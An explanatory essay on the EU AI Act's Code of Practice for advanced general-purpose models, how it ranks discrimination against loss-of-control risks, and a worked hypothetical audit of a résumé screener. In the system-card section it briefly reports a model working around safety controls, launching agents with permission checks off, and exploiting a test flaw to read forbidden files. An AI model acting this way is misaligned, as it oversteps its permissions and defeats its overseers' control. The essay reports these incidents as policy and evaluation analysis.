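General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced ones. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments that these developers can adopt to meet those duties. The European Commission describes the chapter containing these commitments as relevant only to a small number of companies.

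Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is voluntary and that developers may comply with the Act in other ways. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

### From a list of risks to outside evaluation

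The chapter concerns "systemic" risks, which the Act defines as large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Before releasing a model, a developer goes through these steps:

1. It lists risks the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Risks to non-discrimination are among the examples it has to draw on.
2. It keeps those that are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.
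3. It adds four risks that are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation.
4. It works out how each risk could materialise, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
5. Qualified outside evaluators also test the model for each risk. The developer can skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody suitable.
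6. It decides whether the risks are acceptable by criteria it has set and justified, and reports to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models.

A developer can exclude discrimination at the second step. Suppose it finds that its new model prefers men for engineering jobs. Much weaker models have the same fault, so the developer can argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. It then has no duty under the chapter to test further or to hire outside evaluators for this risk. It must still describe to the AI Office how it chose its risks, so officials could question the omission.

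The list of propensities does not change this, because it lists possible causes of systemic risks. Misalignment matters under the chapter mainly because it could cause a loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A chatbot that flatters its users is also misaligned, but they can still switch it off. A developer would probably assess flattery as a risk to public mental health, which has to pass the second step just as discrimination does. The chapter therefore gives catastrophic harm priority over everyday harm, and much of alignment research concerns everyday harm.

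If a developer decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, it must set a standard for what is acceptable. These standards normally define levels of risk by capability, such as how much a model helps someone build a weapon. Capability levels suit discrimination badly, because a model can become more capable without becoming more or less biased. For risks other than the four compulsory ones, the chapter allows other criteria, so the developer could set a maximum gap between men and women in a hiring test.

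### Did the drafters rank discrimination too low?

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, complained that the first draft addressed discrimination "last in the taxonomy, and quite narrowly", despite ample research on bias in existing models (CDT, 2024). The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of optional risks. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* quotes the drafters' explanation that developers would have to define risk levels only for the compulsory risks.

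The drafters explained that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". In reply, CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) reviewed those laws and found gaps. Most of the AI Act's rules on discrimination apply to finished systems, such as hiring tools, not to the models inside them. A vendor that rents a language model for its product must manage only the risks it can reduce through the product's design or by giving users technical information, and it usually can't retrain the model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

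CDT also disputed the idea that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) added that risks to fundamental rights depend on how developers train and fine-tune their models. The hiring experiments by Wang, Shen and Thaler support that point, since alignment training changed how strongly models responded to sex, race and disability. But the Act's definition requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced models, and evidence that developers cause a risk does not establish that. The drafters' reading of the law is therefore defensible, even if the law leaves a gap.

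The final text partly meets the objection. Developers must now consider discrimination and set criteria for it if they identify it as a systemic risk. But outside evaluators still test only the risks the developer has identified. In another joint letter, CDT (2025) had warned that developers could also withhold information about risks they had not selected from companies building on their models. Those companies would include hiring vendors.

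There are good reasons to concentrate on large-scale risks. They include harms that nobody can reverse, such as an epidemic, whereas a court can compensate an applicant whom a model wrongly rejected. Regulators and claimants can also already enforce discrimination law, while few laws require a company to check that it can still control its model. The chapter was never meant to cover everything, either. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, its chairs describe it as a way to comply with "one subset" of the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

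Developers also do not know how customers will use a general-purpose model. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore advises against a fixed standard such as the 80% rule for selection rates. It recommends that developers evaluate models under different conditions and disclose the results so that others can act on them in context. This is a good argument against holding every model to the same impact ratio, but it also supports testing. Testing with paired résumés costs little compared with training an advanced model, and every hiring vendor that uses the model would benefit from the results.

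### The AI Act's duties for hiring tools

The AI Act classes many tools used in recruitment, promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring as "high-risk". The duties for these tools were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A system already on the market by then has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A vendor could therefore avoid most of these duties by releasing a résumé screener in November 2027 and not substantially modifying it. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Ordinary European discrimination law applies in the meantime.

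Some tools may escape the high-risk category. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights warned in *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025) that, without more guidance on which systems are high-risk, the AI Act could lead to loopholes in practice.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, contains the duties that matter most here:

- **Data:** Providers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, harm health and safety or damage fundamental rights, and take steps to correct them. They must also state what they assume the data measure.
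- **Testing:** They must test the system before release against measures and thresholds they have fixed in advance.
- **Accuracy:** The system must be appropriately accurate, and the instructions must state how accurate it is. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups.
- **Feedback:** If a system keeps learning after release, its providers must limit the risk that biased outputs will shape its future inputs.

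These rules combine the two senses of bias more closely than New York City's audit does. The hospital algorithm's makers would have had to write down their assumption that spending on patients measures their need for care. A screener that chose applicants by coin toss would pass New York's audit, but a European provider would have to declare how accurate it was. However, the Act sets no minimum impact ratio or accuracy, and a provider could measure accuracy by how well a screener agrees with recruiters' past decisions.

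To look for discrimination, a company may need to know applicants' race, religion, health or sexual orientation. EU data protection law treats these as "special categories" and generally forbids companies to process them. The Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended this exception from providers of high-risk systems to the employers who use them, and to the makers and users of other systems and models. It justifies the extension on the grounds that preventing discrimination is a substantial public interest, but the extension does not oblige anyone to test for bias. According to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, the Commission had wanted to loosen the condition that such processing be strictly necessary, but the legislators restored it.

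### One system card, two kinds of test

Leading developers publish "system cards", long reports on how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 1 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. (Anthropic released their successors in November; see *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) The card covers discrimination and misalignment in separate chapters, with different methods.

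Anthropic tested for demographic bias with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a public set of questions from 2021. In one, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old attend a book club, and the model must identify who was forgetful. With no further information, the correct answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember people's names, which makes the 22-year-old the correct answer.

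Mythos 5.1 answered every question of the first kind correctly, and 89.9% of the second. The bias score, which measures whether errors lean towards stereotypes, was 0.03% for the first kind and −0.91% for the second. Errors on the second kind therefore hardly leaned either way, though the model was slightly more likely to answer "unknown" when the right answer would have confirmed a stereotype.

| | Demographic bias test | Alignment assessment |
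|---|---|---|
| **Method** | Questions with fixed answers | An automated audit of behaviour, monitoring of real use, tests of honesty, and study of the model's internal activity |
| **Data** | A public question set covering age, race, sex, disability and social class | Test conversations, records of use inside Anthropic, and training data |
| **Threshold** | None stated, though scores nearer zero are better | No single pass mark, but the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment gets an overall rating |
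| **Who did it** | Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic, with one incident reported by an outside tester |

The alignment assessment fills 49 pages, compared with three for the BBQ results. Length is a crude measure, but the alignment tests also cover more realistic behaviour. In fewer than 0.01% of outputs, Anthropic's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety controls or launching other agents with permission checks switched off. An outside tester saw the model use a flaw in its test environment to read files that should have been off limits. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Outside testers' findings feed into Anthropic's judgments on systemic risks, so CDT's concern about who chooses those risks applies here too.

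A near-perfect BBQ score is weak evidence that a model is unbiased in hiring. BBQ measures errors that follow stereotypes, while the aligned models in the hiring experiments favoured women, often against stereotype, when choosing between résumés. The card's section on bias includes no test of such choices.

The alignment chapter's section on "self-recognition bias" may have a more relevant test. *Section 4b*, which summarizes Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether models rate conversations more highly when told that Claude wrote them. That model's preference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. A hiring vendor would want the same test run on résumés, with the results broken down by group.

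Alignment tests can also have more immediate consequences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" alignment evaluations, which a model must go through before wider use inside the company. Outsiders examine system cards, but they can do so without testing the models. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assessed only how transparent and verifiable such documents are.

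### A joint audit, step 1: access and a plan

Suppose a vendor builds a résumé screener on another company's language model and trains it on recruiters' past choices. The screener scores résumés from 0 to 100, and an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70. An outside team will audit the screener for both discrimination and misalignment.

Both inquiries need the exact version of the model in use, with its instructions and cutoff, and permission to run thousands of résumés through it. The discrimination inquiry also needs the employer's records of real applicants. The alignment inquiry also needs the training data and the version of the model from before the vendor trained it, and may need access to the model's internal activity.

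The Code's terms for outside evaluators are a useful template. They cover internal activity, relevant training data and past test results, and suggest that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. But they bind only the developer of the underlying model. If the vendor uses that model through a programming interface, it does not have this information to share, and the team may be able to examine only what the vendor added.

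Before testing, the team and the vendor agree on their measures and thresholds, and the vendor lists every version it tried and rejected. This makes it less likely that the screener passes either inquiry by chance. The two inquiries can share this plan but need separate thresholds, because an impact ratio of 0.8 doesn't measure how often the screener picks good workers.

### Step 2: paired résumés

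The team takes 200 invented résumés and changes one feature at a time. It uses the employer's real job descriptions and instructions, because some models behave differently in simplified tests. The table shows invented results.

| Change | Passed before | Gained a pass | Lost a pass | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 80 | 2 | 2 | 80 |
| Man's name to woman's | 80 | 7 | 6 | 81 |
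| Two-year gap for medical treatment added | 80 | 1 | 19 | 62 |
| Padded to twice the length | 80 | 25 | 1 | 104 |

Both inquiries can use the same résumés, software and statistics. The first row shows how much the screener varies by chance. Changing the name altered 13 decisions, compared with 4 in the second run, although the number of passes barely changed. An audit of selection rates would miss these altered decisions because the ratio between men and women is 0.99. An alignment researcher would see them as a sign that the score is unreliable, while a lawyer would also see that the results of 13 applicants may have depended on their sex. That could be direct discrimination in Europe, but an American claimant would also need to show intent.

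What counts as an error differs for the other changes. Padding adds no qualifications, so the 25 extra passes are mistakes, but they are not discrimination unless some protected group pads its résumés more than others do. The medical gap might matter slightly for a job that requires recent experience. A lawyer would ask whether the employer can justify each of those 19 rejections, and an alignment researcher would ask whether people with such gaps do the job worse.

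Each row compares a person with an altered copy of the same person, whereas an applicant claiming disparate impact would have to compare real groups, whose résumés differ in many ways at once.

### Step 3: tests after optimisation

Passing a test on a fixed set of résumés cannot show how the screener will behave once training or applicants have adapted to it. The proof about audit distributions established this for reward models. The team therefore has another AI repeatedly rewrite each résumé to raise its score without changing any facts.

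Suppose that 60 of 100 qualified applicants and 20 of 100 unqualified ones pass with their original résumés. After rewriting, 90 of the qualified and 70 of the unqualified applicants pass. The share of passing applicants who are qualified falls from 75% to 56%. Alignment researchers look for this kind of failure, in which scores rise but become less informative.

Assessors can reuse the experiment for the discrimination inquiry if they have an estimate of who uses such tools. Suppose half the younger applicants and half the older ones are qualified, so 40% of each group pass with their original résumés. If 80% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones rewrite theirs, 72% of the younger group and 56% of the older group pass, and the impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.78.

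The vendor might respond by retraining the screener to ignore polished writing. No law forbids that, though Title VII would forbid adjusting scores by sex. After any change, the team repeats both sets of tests, in case one bias has replaced another.

### Step 4: outcomes by group and by job

Next, the team looks at what happened to real applicants, one job at a time, because pooled figures can hide disparities. This is mainly the lawyer's step. For the alignment inquiry, the team can use the same records to check whether scores drift over time or vary strangely between jobs, which does not require knowing anyone's race.

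In Europe, a company may use special categories of data for this purpose only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The team therefore uses the invented résumés in step 2 first, and asks for sensitive data only to answer questions it could not answer with them. Sex and age are not special categories, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

The Act also bars other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data. Lawyers may disagree about whether an auditor working for the employer counts as another party, so it is safer for the employer to run the team's program on its own records and hand over only the totals. The employer must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A company that also hires in California would need separate rules for its records there, because the state requires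 them to be kept for four years.

Small numbers will limit the results. Suppose the screener passes 40% of applicants for a nursing job but only 3 of the 12 who disclosed a disability, an impact ratio of about 0.63. If each of the 12 had a 40% chance of passing, three or fewer would still pass about 23% of the time, so the job's records cannot show whether the screener disadvantages applicants who disclose a disability. The alignment researcher's method gives the lawyer better evidence here, because the paired résumés already showed a clear penalty for medical gaps.

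For thresholds, an American audit could use the four-fifths rule and a test of statistical significance. European law has no equivalent fixed ratio, so the team would apply the threshold it agreed with the vendor in step 1.

### Step 5: validity

Both inquiries depend on whether high scorers do the job better. Finding out requires a study like the one that could have tested the pymetrics games. The employer would hire some applicants who scored below 70, and the people who later assess everyone's work would not know the scores.

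The study should use more than one measure of performance. Suppose managers rate 70% of high scorers and 50% of low scorers as good, but 62% of high scorers and 60% of low scorers pass a practical test. The screener may have learned whom managers like, perhaps because the recruiters who supplied its training data liked the same people. An alignment researcher would treat the practical test results as a warning of this, but an employer could still present the managers' ratings in court as evidence that the screener is job related.

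Both inquiries can use this study. Under Title VII it matters only once a claimant has proved a disparity, but weak validity always concerns the alignment researcher. The remedy is a better training target, such as performance on the practical test. The vendor would have to check that target for bias too, since a timed test might disadvantage some disabled workers.

### Step 6: reporting and legal exposure

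One technical report can give the methods, the results for each job, the missing data and the versions the vendor rejected. The Code asks developers to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the team could do the same with its invented résumés without exposing any applicant. The conclusions need to be separate, because both fields can use the finding that the name changed 13 decisions, but whether the employer broke the law depends on the country, the job and the employer's justification.

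Disclosure practices differ between the two fields. Under the Code, a developer may not retaliate against independent evaluators who monitor its model after release and follow certain rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. The attorneys general who wrote to chatbot companies in 2025 also wanted outsiders to be free to publish. Workday, by contrast, kept its bias tests confidential. If lawyers direct the joint audit in the same way, the vendor may be able to keep the discrimination results confidential, but the alignment results would probably become confidential too, and other developers could not learn from them.

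The vendor could publish the facts and keep its lawyers' advice about them private, but a rejected applicant could still use the published table in court, including as evidence of what the employer knew. A serious case might also reach the AI Office. Under the Code, if a model's involvement leads to a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, its developer must report the incident within 15 days of learning of that involvement. The Code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but nothing in it stops an applicant from suing over the same facts.
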